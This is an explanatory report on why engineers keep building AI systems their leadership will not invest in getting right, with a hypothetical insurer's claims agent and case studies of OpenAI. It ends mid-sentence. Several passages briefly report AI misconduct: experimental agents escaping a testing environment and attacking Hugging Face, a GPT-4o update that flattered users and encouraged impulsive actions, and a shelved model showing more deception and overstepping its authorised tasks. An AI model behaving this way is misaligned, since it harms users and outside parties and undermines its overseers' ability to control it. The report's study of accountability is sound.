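# Why technical staff keep building systems their organization does not care to get right

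## What it means for an organization not to care, and why safety depends on staff

Engineers, testers and data scientists often keep building a system after seeing that their organization's leaders will not spend the time or money to make it work properly. Psychologists, management researchers and economists have each studied parts of this behaviour, mostly without AI in mind. It matters for AI because companies now let AI systems make decisions that affect people's health, money and safety, and the staff who build and run those systems are often the only people who can see a fault early. Anyone who runs, audits or works in such a team has to judge whether its members will notice faults, whether they will object, and whether objecting will achieve anything.

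In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an insurer is about to hand its medical claims to an AI agent, which will check each claim against the policy and decide it without a person's approval. Every week the agent will handle 10,000 claims that the insurer ought to pay. It will wrongly refuse 3% of them, which is 300 a week, or about 15,600 a year. Leadership tracks only handling time, and a wrong refusal counts as a handled claim just as a payment does. An engineer on a team of eight finds the error before launch.

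### What leaders will give up

In this report, leaders are indifferent if they will not give up time, money or features to make a system work properly, whatever they say or feel about it. A chief executive who loses sleep over wrong refusals is still indifferent if she will not delay the launch or pay for a fix. If she delays the launch by a month to get the system right, she is not indifferent, even if she finds the subject tedious.

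The idea comes from research on safety climate, which is workers' shared sense of how much safety really counts where they work. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) distinguishes the priorities managers espouse from those they enact. Most companies, if not all, have a formal policy that puts employee safety first, so workers learn very little from the policy. They learn more from what managers do when safety conflicts with speed or cost. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) argues that if managers repeatedly ignore safety issues, or attend to them only when production allows, workers conclude that speed is what gets rewarded. Both papers concern workers' own physical safety, in which they have an obvious stake. A wrong refusal harms a stranger, so the engineer at the insurer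 probably has even less reason to resist the pressure for speed.

Every organization turns down some fixes, so one refused request does not establish indifference. Zohar and Luria's account requires a clear and stable pattern. They also found real differences between work groups within a single organization, which they attributed to supervisors' discretion in applying company procedures. So a team can have an indifferent manager under a careful board, or the reverse.

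*Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) develops a leadership questionnaire for organizations built around AI, and it scores "Costly Ethical Enforcement" separately from setting ethical boundaries and from personal accountability.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the best overview of how common the problem is. It reviews 161 studies of practitioners doing "responsible AI" work, such as work on fairness, privacy and safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development, and several describe leaders pushing back when it would cost money or delay a launch. Most of the studies rest on interviews, with 27 participants on average, so the count reflects how often practitioners report the problem, not what share of companies has it. The review also found progress, with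 studies since 2023 describing established fairness-testing procedures and dedicated roles where earlier ones found individual advocates improvising.

### Malice, ignorance and honest disagreement

Malicious leaders want the harmful result, or at least something that cannot exist without it. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. One, a contractor, had to build a model to find customers likely to take on "unsustainable amounts of debt" so that a client could profit from high-interest loans. Better engineering would have made that system more harmful. Indifferent leaders, by contrast, would welcome a correct system if they had to give up nothing for it, so staff can get a fix past them if it takes little enough time and money.

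Ignorance is harder to separate from indifference because the two look alike to staff lower in the organization. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) argues that ethical concerns get lost in software organizations even when everyone means well. Developers know how the system behaves in detail, while managers and domain experts know who will use it and under what conditions, and judging a harm usually requires both kinds of knowledge. Gogoll's example is also an insurer, where nobody puts together what the data engineer, the actuaries and the lawyers each know. The engineer knows that one step in a pricing system converts addresses into neighbourhood demographics, the actuaries know that the output sets health and life premiums, and the lawyers know that pricing by race is often illegal.

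This is a serious objection to blaming leaders quickly. The leaders of the hypothetical insurer watch only handling time, so they may not know about the refusals. But ignorance is no longer a defence once they can easily find out. If the engineer proposes checking a few hundred decisions by hand each week and the leaders decline, they have refused to give up a small amount of time for correctness, which meets the definition of not caring.

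Honest disagreement also differs from not caring, because leaders have looked at the same evidence and judge the risk to be smaller, or worth running. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, a field where nearly everyone is committed to the cause. An investigator working with dark-web intelligence was willing to exploit any data point that might expose trafficking, whatever the consequences for privacy. Another participant, whose organization runs a support chatbot for people who may be exploited, kept no accounts and collected no internet addresses, because traceable data could put a user in danger. A third built tools for police and border agencies but still accepted weaker investigations to protect human rights. None of them is indifferent, although the evidence is what people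 told interviewers, and some may not act on the commitments they described. The chatbot's designers did give up personalized help, which would have been useful, to keep users safe.

At the insurer, leaders might answer that human clerks make more mistakes than the agent. If they have checked this, and would have delayed the launch if the clerks had turned out to make fewer, then they disagree with the engineer about risk. If nobody has checked or intends to, they are making the claim without caring whether it is true.

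### Why AI deployment leans on staff

Many faults in AI systems are visible only to the people who build, test or operate them. Gogoll gives the examples of a validation routine that silently drops malformed records and a cache (a temporary store) that keeps user data for 72 hours after a deletion request. No user would see either. At the insurer, each patient sees one refusal letter and cannot know that the insurer wrongly sent 299 others the same week. A regulator or journalist could work out the error rate only from data the insurer holds, and outsiders mostly see what a company chooses to show.

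Research on whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing or danger outside the normal chain of command, is consistent with this. In at least 90% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower worked for the organization at fault. That figure covers only whistleblowing cases, so it cannot show that outsiders rarely find faults. The legal paper *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that whistleblowing has worked particularly well where insiders know much more than outsiders, as in corporate wrongdoing, and suggests that AI is such a case. But according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), existing US protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, while private companies build most of the large general-purpose models.

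Outsiders sometimes discover a failure before the organization does. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack by its experimental AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their testing environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Hugging Face, as a technology company, was able to recognize the attack and trace it, which three hundred scattered patients would find much harder. Even so, it could raise the alarm only once the harm had begun.

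### The steps an objection must pass

Between a fault and a changed decision lie six steps. At the insurer they look like this:

1. The engineer notices that the agent is refusing valid claims.
2. She feels responsible, and does not assume that the fault belongs to the claims department or the model's supplier.
3. She decides to act on it.
4. She speaks to someone with authority over the launch.
5. That person hears her, in the sense of treating the warning as a reason to reconsider.
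6. The decision changes: the insurer delays the launch, fixes the agent or sends refusals to a human.

An objection has no effect if it fails at any one step. In Gogoll's hypothetical example, a decision raises ten ethical issues, and people in the organization are in a position to see six of them, recognize three and act on one.

Sometimes an organization acts on an objection. Widder and colleagues interviewed an engineer who had reported a possible error in simulations of construction cranes after several serious crane accidents had put everyone on edge. The company, which already wanted correct simulations, investigated at once and traced the problem to a data-entry error. Another interviewee proposed making virtual-reality software usable with one hand and was told that "nobody asked for it". She had noticed a problem, cared about it and spoken up, but she was not heard. The participants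 were volunteers with concerns, so the study can show at which step objections fail but not how often they fail.

An objection can also fail just before launch even when leadership is not indifferent, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. Before the company updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name the fault, which was sycophancy. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Automated evaluations looked good and trial users seemed to like the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considered holding the update back because of the testers' concerns, launched it anyway, and began a full rollback three days after completing the release. It called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block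 future launches even when the metrics look good. This is the company's account of its own mistake, so it deserves some caution. Still, OpenAI gave something up by withdrawing the update within days, and misjudgement seems a better description than indifference.

People can respond to a concern with voice, silence or exit. Voice is telling someone with authority about a problem in the hope of changing it. Silence is knowingly keeping a concern from people who could act on it, so an engineer who never noticed the refusals is not silent in this sense. Exit is leaving the project or the organization. The economist Albert Hirschman compared exit and voice in 1970. The two can work together, since a threat to leave may strengthen an objection, but the threat may also have no effect. An engineer at a payday lender told Widder and colleagues that if he threatened to quit over the business model,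 the founders would let him go. Many people voice a concern, fail to change the decision and keep building.

### Three explanations, and the ordinary reasons for staying

Three research traditions explain much of what goes wrong along the way.

Moral disengagement, a theory developed mainly by the psychologist Albert Bandura, describes how people switch off their moral standards so they can take part in harm without blaming themselves. It explains why someone who has noticed a fault may not feel responsible for it, and so may never decide to act.

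Barry Staw and other management researchers have studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a course of action after evidence that it is failing, since the 1970s. The concept mainly explains why leaders do not hear a warning or change the decision, particularly when they approved the project themselves.

Research on career incentives covers what employers reward with pay and promotion. It also covers how people behave when they want present and future employers to think well of their ability, which economists call career concerns. It explains why a person who feels responsible may still decide not to act or speak up, and why a manager may prefer not to hear about problems.

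None of the three covers noticing in much detail. Gogoll's account is more useful here. It holds that engineers have rich categories for speed, cost and reliability, and that a decision that makes sense in those terms gives them no reason to consider it in others. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports an example from a company that had invested heavily in templates and training for responsible AI. When asked about possible concerns after several project meetings, a data scientist immediately answered that the project had none. Practitioners there also overlooked privacy and safety risks when a project did not directly involve gender or race.

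People also stay because they like the work, need the salary, or believe the product does good. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 software developers by researchers in Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, so regret had evidently not made them leave. About 74% said they would build a feature that restricts certain freedoms, such as a security tool that surveils citizens, though some of them may think such a tool justified. Two company founders interviewed for the article said developers often start out idealistic, fear they could not find another job, and earn enough to look away.

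The insurer's engineer may reason that 9,700 people a week will get a quick, correct answer, and that the agent is worth launching on balance. She could be right. Any claim that moral disengagement, escalation or career incentives keeps her on the project has to explain her behavior better than this simpler account, and the accounts predict different things. If she stays because she believes in the product, good evidence that it does more harm than good should change what she does. If she fears for her career, the same evidence should change little until someone protects her job. Escalation predicts that money already spent will keep a project going even when its prospects are no better than a new one's.

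Moral disengagement is the hardest to tell from sincere belief, because "it helps far more people than it hurts" can be either a fair judgement or an excuse. One partial check is to ask competent people who did not help build the agent whether they accept the reason.

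## How to tell whether leadership cares about getting a system right

An engineer or auditor can judge leaders better by what they have done than by what they say, so the six questions below are about past conduct. A good answer includes a date, a name or a document. It helps to separately ask a leader and two or three people who do the work, because they may remember the same launch very differently.

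| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did leaders last give up to make a system correct? | A launch they delayed, a feature they cut or money they spent, at a real cost to themselves | Statements of principle, or a sacrifice that cost nothing |
| Who can stop a release, and when did they last do it? | A named person outside the product team who has stopped one and still has the job | A committee that has approved everything, or someone the head of product can overrule |
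| How does testing time compare with the schedule? | When development runs late, the launch moves too | When development runs late, testing shrinks |
| What does the organization measure? | Errors as well as speed and cost, with an error level that halts the work | Speed, volume and cost only |
| Who is fixing the known faults? | Named people with time for it and a deadline | Nobody, or people whose other work always comes first |
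| What happened to the last person who brought bad news? | Leaders looked into it, and the person still has work of the same standing | The person lost influence or left, or nobody can remember any bad news |

One worrying answer does not establish indifference, and any of these questions can mislead.

### How the answers can mislead

A sacrifice is weaker evidence that leaders care about getting a system right if they made it to protect themselves. Suppose the hypothetical insurer postponed a claims system last year because the system was overpaying. The delay suggests that its leaders care about the insurer's money, but it is a poor guide to what they will do about wrong refusals, which save the insurer money at least until patients appeal. Leaders who act only after a journalist has called may likewise be trying to avoid bad publicity. A new team may not yet have had occasion to give anything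 up.

If nobody has ever stopped a release, that doesn't prove leadership is indifferent, because teams may be fixing faults before they ask for approval. An auditor can check by asking for a case where a team withdrew a request or came back with changes. It is a worse mistake to treat the existence of a committee as proof that leadership cares. Deng and colleagues found that boards for reviewing algorithms are still rare, and that existing ones often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the main development process.

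Testing time is easy to compare if the organization keeps its old schedules. Say the insurer planned 20 weeks for the agent and reserved the last four for testing. Development ran three weeks late, the launch date didn't change, and the testers got one week, so testing fell from 20% of the schedule to 5%. This could be harmless if the team had automated most of its tests in the meantime, so the auditor should ask which tests the team dropped.

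Organizations can also measure errors without learning much. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. At the insurer, a count of successful appeals would understate the errors because it would miss patients who were wrongly refused but did not appeal. A small team that reads 50 refusals by hand each Friday might know more about the system's errors than a team with an impressive dashboard.

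A long list of known faults is ambiguous, because a team that looks for faults will find more of them. How long the serious faults have been open and how many hours their owners spent on them last month are better guides than the total.

Asking what happened to the last person who brought bad news probably gets the most revealing answer, but also the least reliable, because it is a single case and people leave jobs for many reasons. Those who suffered most for speaking up may have left, so it helps to ask former staff too, though some will have grievances of their own. If nobody can remember any bad news, either the systems have been very good or people have stopped reporting problems, and the second is more likely in a team that builds complicated software.

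### What moves leaders, and where their support stays on paper

Practitioners in the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed described four ways of persuading teams and leaders to support responsible-AI work. They can make the work easier, for example by building checks into tools the team already uses. They can argue that it protects long-term profit and reputation. They can point to customers who want it. In two studies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customer demand for it became visible. They can also cite regulation, which often works even before anyone enforces it. The prospect of scrutiny has led companies to write policies, create roles and find money. This argument works especially well in companies with established legal and compliance staff.

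None of the four requires leaders to care about correctness for its own sake. Each makes the work cheaper or makes neglecting it more expensive. The engineer may therefore get her fix from leaders who are indifferent by the definition used here, but their support may go no further than the reason for it. If the insurer improves its agent because a large employer complained about refusals, it may improve the agent only for that employer's staff. Several of the studies report the same worry about arguments from profit. Companies sometimes adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only where these suited the business.

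Leadership support is most often nominal when leaders require a task but assign nobody to do it. Organizations in finance, human resources and healthcare often formally required fairness testing, but rarely supported it systematically or assigned people with the necessary expertise. Some practitioners said their organizations had told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Product teams set the deadlines for responsible-AI staff, which often left time only for a superficial evaluation, and documentation became a formality.

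Regulation can make this worse. Deng and colleagues cite legal research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building up professional human-resources departments. The procedures these departments create can become detached from what the organization does, and courts may still accept them as evidence of diligence. Deng and colleagues suspect that something similar is starting in responsible AI. They suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified, which is close to asking what leaders gave up.

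One sign of real support is that some companies now count good documentation of a model's continuing evaluation towards practitioners' performance targets. This is better evidence than a policy, because it gives people a personal reason to spend time on the work.

Practitioners and researchers believe the four arguments persuade leaders, but only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, so we can't tell from this literature how much any argument changes a leader's decision. Most of the studies concern older, predictive machine learning, and the reviewers call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI, though their findings are unflattering to the industry.

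### A parallel from secure coding

Software security resembles the insurer's refusals in that a product can ship and sell well with a serious hole that nobody notices until someone exploits it. Managers often take security for granted and never ask for it, but laboratory studies have found that most developers won't consider it unless asked.

Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2025), in *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL*, surveyed 863 people who write code in organizations of more than one person, recruited over three months through developer communities on social media. They counted how many of twelve common secure-coding practices each respondent's organization followed. They also asked about the organization's security culture, including how highly the team prioritized security, how often it came up in team communications and how much time people spent on it.

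A more supportive environment was associated with a larger number of good practices, with a correlation of 0.63 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The number of practices correlated much more weakly with the size of the organization (0.28) and the respondent's own interest in security (0.20). This suggests that an auditor learns more from what a team makes time for than from the size of the company or the enthusiasm of its engineers. However, the 0.63 is probably somewhat inflated, because a few of the culture questions ask about tools and hours, which are close to being practices themselves.

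Earlier work by Ryan and colleagues on the same survey found workplaces that followed many of the practices and still appeared to have a poor security culture. One respondent described a tracking system that held all the right bugs and fixes, in an organization that did not allow enough time to check whether the fixes worked. An auditor who checked only whether the team tracked bugs would have missed this problem.

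Ninety-six percent of respondents said they were somewhat or very likely to raise a security concern about their current project, and most said they would go to a manager. These answers only state intentions, though Ryan and colleagues read them as a sign of confidence that organizations can deal with such problems. Because nearly everyone answers yes, the question can't be used to tell good workplaces from bad ones. "Do people here feel able to speak up?" probably has the same weakness, so it is better to ask what happened the last time someone spoke up.

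About 30% of the survey's respondents said their organization or team had suffered a security breach, and another 27% did not know. The most useful finding for judging leaders is that after almost half of the breaches whose effects respondents described, security rose in priority only for a short time or not at all. One respondent's description of the improvement, "ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL", gave the paper its title. Promises made in the weeks after an incident are therefore weak evidence that leaders care. An auditor should look at an incident at least a year old and check which of the new tests, staff and rules still exist.

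The respondents volunteered and may be more interested in security than most developers. They also reported on their own workplaces, and the correlations cannot establish that good culture causes good practice.

### Shortage, disagreement or indifference

Leaders who turn down a fix usually say that they have nobody to do it or that the risk is small. Either reason can be true, but a leader who doesn't care could easily give the same one. The engineer can test whether the leader is sincere by making an offer that a sincere leader would probably accept and an indifferent one would refuse.

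The insurer's leaders might say that no engineer is free to reduce the wrong refusals. An engineer can test this by proposing to launch on only a tenth of the claims, which would cut the wrong refusals from about 300 a week to 30 and need almost no extra staff. If the leaders accept, they were short of people, but if they insist on the full launch, they are unwilling to give up speed, and hiring would not have changed that. Where new staff went is also evidence. If the company hired four people for a new feature in the same quarter, it had money for staff and chose to spend it on the feature.

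Some companies, particularly small ones, really do lack resources. Deng and colleagues report that startups find it harder than large technology companies to support responsible-AI work, because they are struggling to survive. That explains why a startup tests less, but it does not oblige the startup to launch what it has not tested.

When leaders and an engineer disagree about a risk, the engineer can offer to settle it with a test. Suppose the leaders believe that the agent wrongly refuses 1% of valid claims, and the engineer believes it is 3%. Experienced clerks pick 400 past claims that the insurer ought to pay, and the team runs the agent on them. The agent should wrongly refuse about 4 claims if the leaders are right and about 12 if the engineer is right. Before the test, both sides agree in writing to delay the launch if there are 8 or more wrong refusals. If the true rate is 1%, this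 rule will delay the launch unnecessarily about 5% of the time. If it is 3%, the rule will allow the launch about 9% of the time. At ten minutes a claim, the clerks need about 67 hours, or less than two weeks of one person's time.

Leaders who agree to the test and abide by the result disagreed honestly with the engineer, whoever turns out to be right. Those who refuse the test, or agree to it and then launch despite 14 wrong refusals, did not take their own view of the risk seriously enough to check it. Some risks are too rare or too new to show up in a sample of 400. For those, the best available question is what evidence would make leaders stop, and whether anyone is looking for it.

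### OpenAI in 2026

The evidence on whether OpenAI's leadership cares is mixed. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to a Reuters report that month, "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) also attributes the delay to safety concerns.

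This is strong evidence on two of the questions. Leaders gave up a planned release of a flagship model in a very competitive market because of the company's own test results. Two things weaken the evidence a little. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so commercial caution might have led to the same decision. The company was also under close scrutiny, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face about two months earlier. The delay lasted only weeks, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

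David Robinson resigned from OpenAI days after news of the shelving and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked there for three and a half years. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its models, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, so he was well placed to compare testing time with the schedule. He wrote that OpenAI sprints from one launch to the next and is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

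OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The shelving supports the second claim.

Some readers distrusted Robinson's motives. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes comments saying that people who quit AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they held and sold. The request is fair, but having money doesn't make someone's criticism of a former employer wrong, even if it may explain why they feel free to criticize.

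Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson saying that his colleagues are smart, work hard and "try to make good choices". According to Сизов's *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (2026), Robinson's essay suggests that OpenAI shares its problems with Silicon Valley generally. Сизов compares the essay with a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic who had quit shortly before.

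Much of the dispute is about the risk of iterative deployment, and people who care a great deal about safety could disagree about it. OpenAI uses the term for releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's reasoning. OpenAI once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single leap but now sees a series of steadily more useful systems, so it concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the present one. Robinson accepts that trial and error has served OpenAI well. But he objects, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), that the method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

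OpenAI's earlier record is less reassuring. When Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in 2024, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Fortune also reported that year that the team never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. If so, OpenAI did not keep a public commitment while it found computing power for its products, and a shortage alone probably doesn't explain that.

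OpenAI's release procedure has also had at least one lapse. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Before OpenAI's board of directors temporarily removed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, it had discovered that he "had not been forthcoming" about several matters, including a breach of the company's Deployment Safety Board protocols. An auditor who asked only whether OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board would have missed the breach.

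How OpenAI treats people who bring bad news is harder to judge. In 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts, then publicly admitted that this was a mistake. Robinson resigned of his own accord, and Bot Mutiny notes no reported connection between his departure and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

OpenAI's leaders did give up a release, so on this evidence it would be wrong to call them simply indifferent. They may well be more careful about what they release than about the pace of work beforehand. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a test at the point of launch, whereas Robinson complains about the constant hurry, and the attack on Hugging Face came from experimental agents during testing. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the agents' escape, which leaves open whether OpenAI knew about the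 signs and carried on, or missed them, perhaps because too few people were watching. That distinction matters most in judging whether its leaders cared.

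## How builders come to feel a defect is not their responsibility

Even after the insurer's engineer notices the wrong refusals, she will probably do nothing about them unless she feels they are partly her problem. Many conscientious people don't feel that way. The best-known explanation is moral disengagement, which Bandura set out in 1986 as part of a broader theory of how people control their own behaviour.

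### Bandura's theory

According to Bandura, people mostly behave decently because they compare what they are about to do with their moral standards and expect to feel guilty if they do something wrong. The engineer, for example, would not take a cheque from a patient's letterbox even if she were certain nobody would find out.

This restraint fails when a person stops connecting the act with the standard. The engineer may still believe it is wrong to keep sick people's money from them. But if she thinks of the refusals as a rounding error or the claims department's business, she has no reason to expect guilt, and nothing holds her back. Her standards haven't changed, so she can be scrupulous in the rest of her life. Bandura used the idea to explain political and military violence and later, with others, corporate wrongdoing.

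He described eight mechanisms that break the connection. *Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore, Detert and colleagues, 2012) groups them by whether they make the act look better, make the person feel less responsible, or make the victim's suffering seem smaller or less important. The table follows the paper's order and adds what an engineer at the insurer might say.

| Mechanism | How it works | What the engineer might say |
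|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The act serves a greater good | "Sick people will get their money in minutes instead of weeks." |
| Euphemistic labelling | A harmless name hides the harm | "There's a bit of noise in the approvals." |
| Advantageous comparison | Something worse makes the act look minor | "Other insurers refuse claims on purpose." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Someone in authority ordered or allowed it | "The head of claims approved the launch." |
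| Diffusion of responsibility | The group did it, so no single person did | "Eight of us built this." |
| Distortion of consequences | The harm seems small | "Anyone we refuse by mistake can appeal." |
| Dehumanization | The victims don't deserve ordinary consideration | "Claimants are all scroungers." |
| Attribution of blame | The victims brought it on themselves | "They should have filled in the form properly." |

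Most of these excuses come from ordinary features of organizations. Moore and colleagues point out that people in a hierarchy can hold a superior responsible, people in a team can share responsibility with colleagues, and belonging to an organization makes it easier to play down harm to outsiders. Technical vocabulary can also contribute. The insurer's term for a patient who wrongly goes unpaid is "false negative", which may soothe the engineer's conscience even though she didn't choose it for that purpose.

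### Measuring moral disengagement at work

Moore and colleagues wanted a questionnaire short enough to use in real workplaces. They tried 74 statements on 454 employed adults and, after further testing, kept eight, one for each mechanism. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the average is their score. The statement for attribution of blame is "People who get mistreated have usually done something to bring it on themselves." The one for distortion of consequences is that taking credit for other people's ideas is "no big deal". Another is that people should be excused for doing questionable things if an authority figure told them to.

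The researchers then checked whether people with higher scores behaved worse.

| Participants | Measure of misconduct | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| About 240 US undergraduates | Their own reports of cheating, lying and stealing | 0.31 |
| About 250 MBA students | Choosing, in a case exercise, to send a client a fraudulent fax | 0.23 |
| 225 US undergraduates | Choosing, in an exercise, to make a subordinate take the blame for an error | 0.23 |
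| About 130 employees | A supervisor's rating of their unethical behaviour at work | 0.47 |
| About 130 employees | A coworker's rating of the same behaviour | 0.52 |

A correlation of 0.23 is weak, and even one of 0.52 leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The fax exercise shows the size of the effect more clearly. Eighteen percent of the students said they would send the fax. After the researchers allowed for differences in moral reasoning and ethical outlook, each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of saying so by 2.15. A student with an 18% chance of saying yes would therefore have about a 32% chance with a score one point higher.

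The workplace correlations are the strongest, and they don't depend on people admitting misconduct. But they involve personal misconduct, such as padding expenses, drinking on the job or making racial remarks, which doesn't closely resemble continuing work that an employer has assigned and pays for. It is reasonable to guess that the same tendency affects what an engineer does about a defect, but these studies didn't test that.

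In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) pooled the research on moral disengagement at work and found that people who morally disengage more also commit more misconduct. They also perform worse at their own tasks, help less beyond their formal duties and are more inclined to leave.

The link to misconduct arose partly because people expected to feel less guilt, as Bandura predicted, and partly because they were less aware that a moral issue existed. A habit of excusing problems may therefore also keep people from seeing them, so noticing a fault and feeling responsible for it are less clearly separate than a list of steps suggests.

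Hiring people of good character probably won't solve the problem. Ogunfowora and colleagues found that moral disengagement was linked to misconduct about as strongly when it arose in a specific situation as when it was a lasting trait, so people who rarely make excuses can still do damage when they do. Abusive supervision and office politics were strong enablers of disengagement, while ethical leadership and fair treatment were relatively weak deterrents. A company may therefore gain more by removing one abusive manager than by asking the rest to set a good example.

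### AI developers and the problem of many hands

*Moral Engagement and Disengagement in Health Care AI Development* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 40 people who built machine-learning tools that make predictions for US health care. These developers are the closest real counterparts to the insurer's engineer. Twenty-eight of them (70%) said something that showed moral engagement, but most of those 28 showed only awareness that a moral issue existed. Fewer accepted responsibility, connected the issue with their own values or identified something they could do. The researchers also found eight categories of disengagement, which either minimized the potential harm or deflected responsibility for preventing it. They warn that regulators who plan to rely on developers to reduce harm may have limited success unless developers learn how far their responsibilities extend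 and how to meet them.

One reason builders come to feel a defect is not their responsibility is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any one person responsible for it. Griffin, Green and Welie (2024), in *The Ethical Wisdom of AI Developers*, note that dozens or even hundreds of developers may build pieces of an AI system without seeing the whole. In 2022 they interviewed 40 developers from around the world. One of them, a roboticist, said that nobody asks about ethical issues during development, but that people come back to the developer if there are complaints.

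Sharing the work on a system doesn't divide the responsibility for its defects, but builders are tempted to think it does, partly because the division looks like arithmetic. The insurer's agent will wrongly refuse about 15,600 claims a year, and each of the eight engineers who built it might feel responsible for only 1,950. But if any one of them could get the agent fixed by reporting the error, each could have prevented all 15,600 refusals.

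When engineers rely on each other to report an error, it can also go unreported. If each of the eight engineers has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. If each reasons that seven others could report it, and the individual chance falls to 5% as a result, the chance that nobody does rises to about 66%. These figures assume that the engineers decide independently. Colleagues who talk to each other don't, and they could agree on who will report the error.

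Modular software makes it easier for builders to feel that a defect is not their responsibility. In a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, who mostly assembled systems from components other people had made. The engineers often thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their agency, capability or responsibility, and tended to leave those questions to people earlier or later in the supply chain.

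Suppose the insurer's agent has three parts. One team's software reads the claim, another's finds the relevant clause in the policy, and a supplier's language model makes the decision. Each part is right 99% of the time and meets its target. If the errors are independent and each one causes a refusal, the agent handles about 97% of valid claims correctly (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) and wrongly refuses the other 3%. Every team can truthfully say that its part works. Even conscientious teams would miss the problem unless somebody tested the whole agent and was responsible for acting on the result.

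Some developers who seem disengaged may just have nowhere to take a concern. Of the 40 people Griffin and colleagues interviewed, 27 said that at some time in the previous five years they had not known the ethical thing to do with a dataset or model. Those 27 described where they had gone for help, and the others said where they would go. Fifteen named colleagues and 11 named managers, but nine said there was nowhere to go. None had consulted a code of ethics or said they would.

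*Excuses, excuses* (2025), a later article from the same group, examines the many-hands excuse using existing interviews with developers. It concludes that developers think they are responsible for more than their narrow role, but lack a professional community that could scrutinize their choices. If that is right, giving them peers to consult might do more than appealing to their conscience.

### Excusing a problem or not seeing it

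Ignorance can also easily look like an excuse. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, a data scientist immediately said that a project had no responsible-AI concerns, and might have been avoiding an uncomfortable question. Other behaviour at the same company looked evasive too. One data scientist filled in a design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessment templates only afterwards, to show clients that it had complied.

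A follow-up experiment by the researchers suggests that much of this was a failure to notice. Twenty-nine practitioners looked for possible harms in their own projects, first without help and then with two short AI-written stories about how the system might hurt someone. The stories were generic for one group and concrete, surprising and severe for the other.

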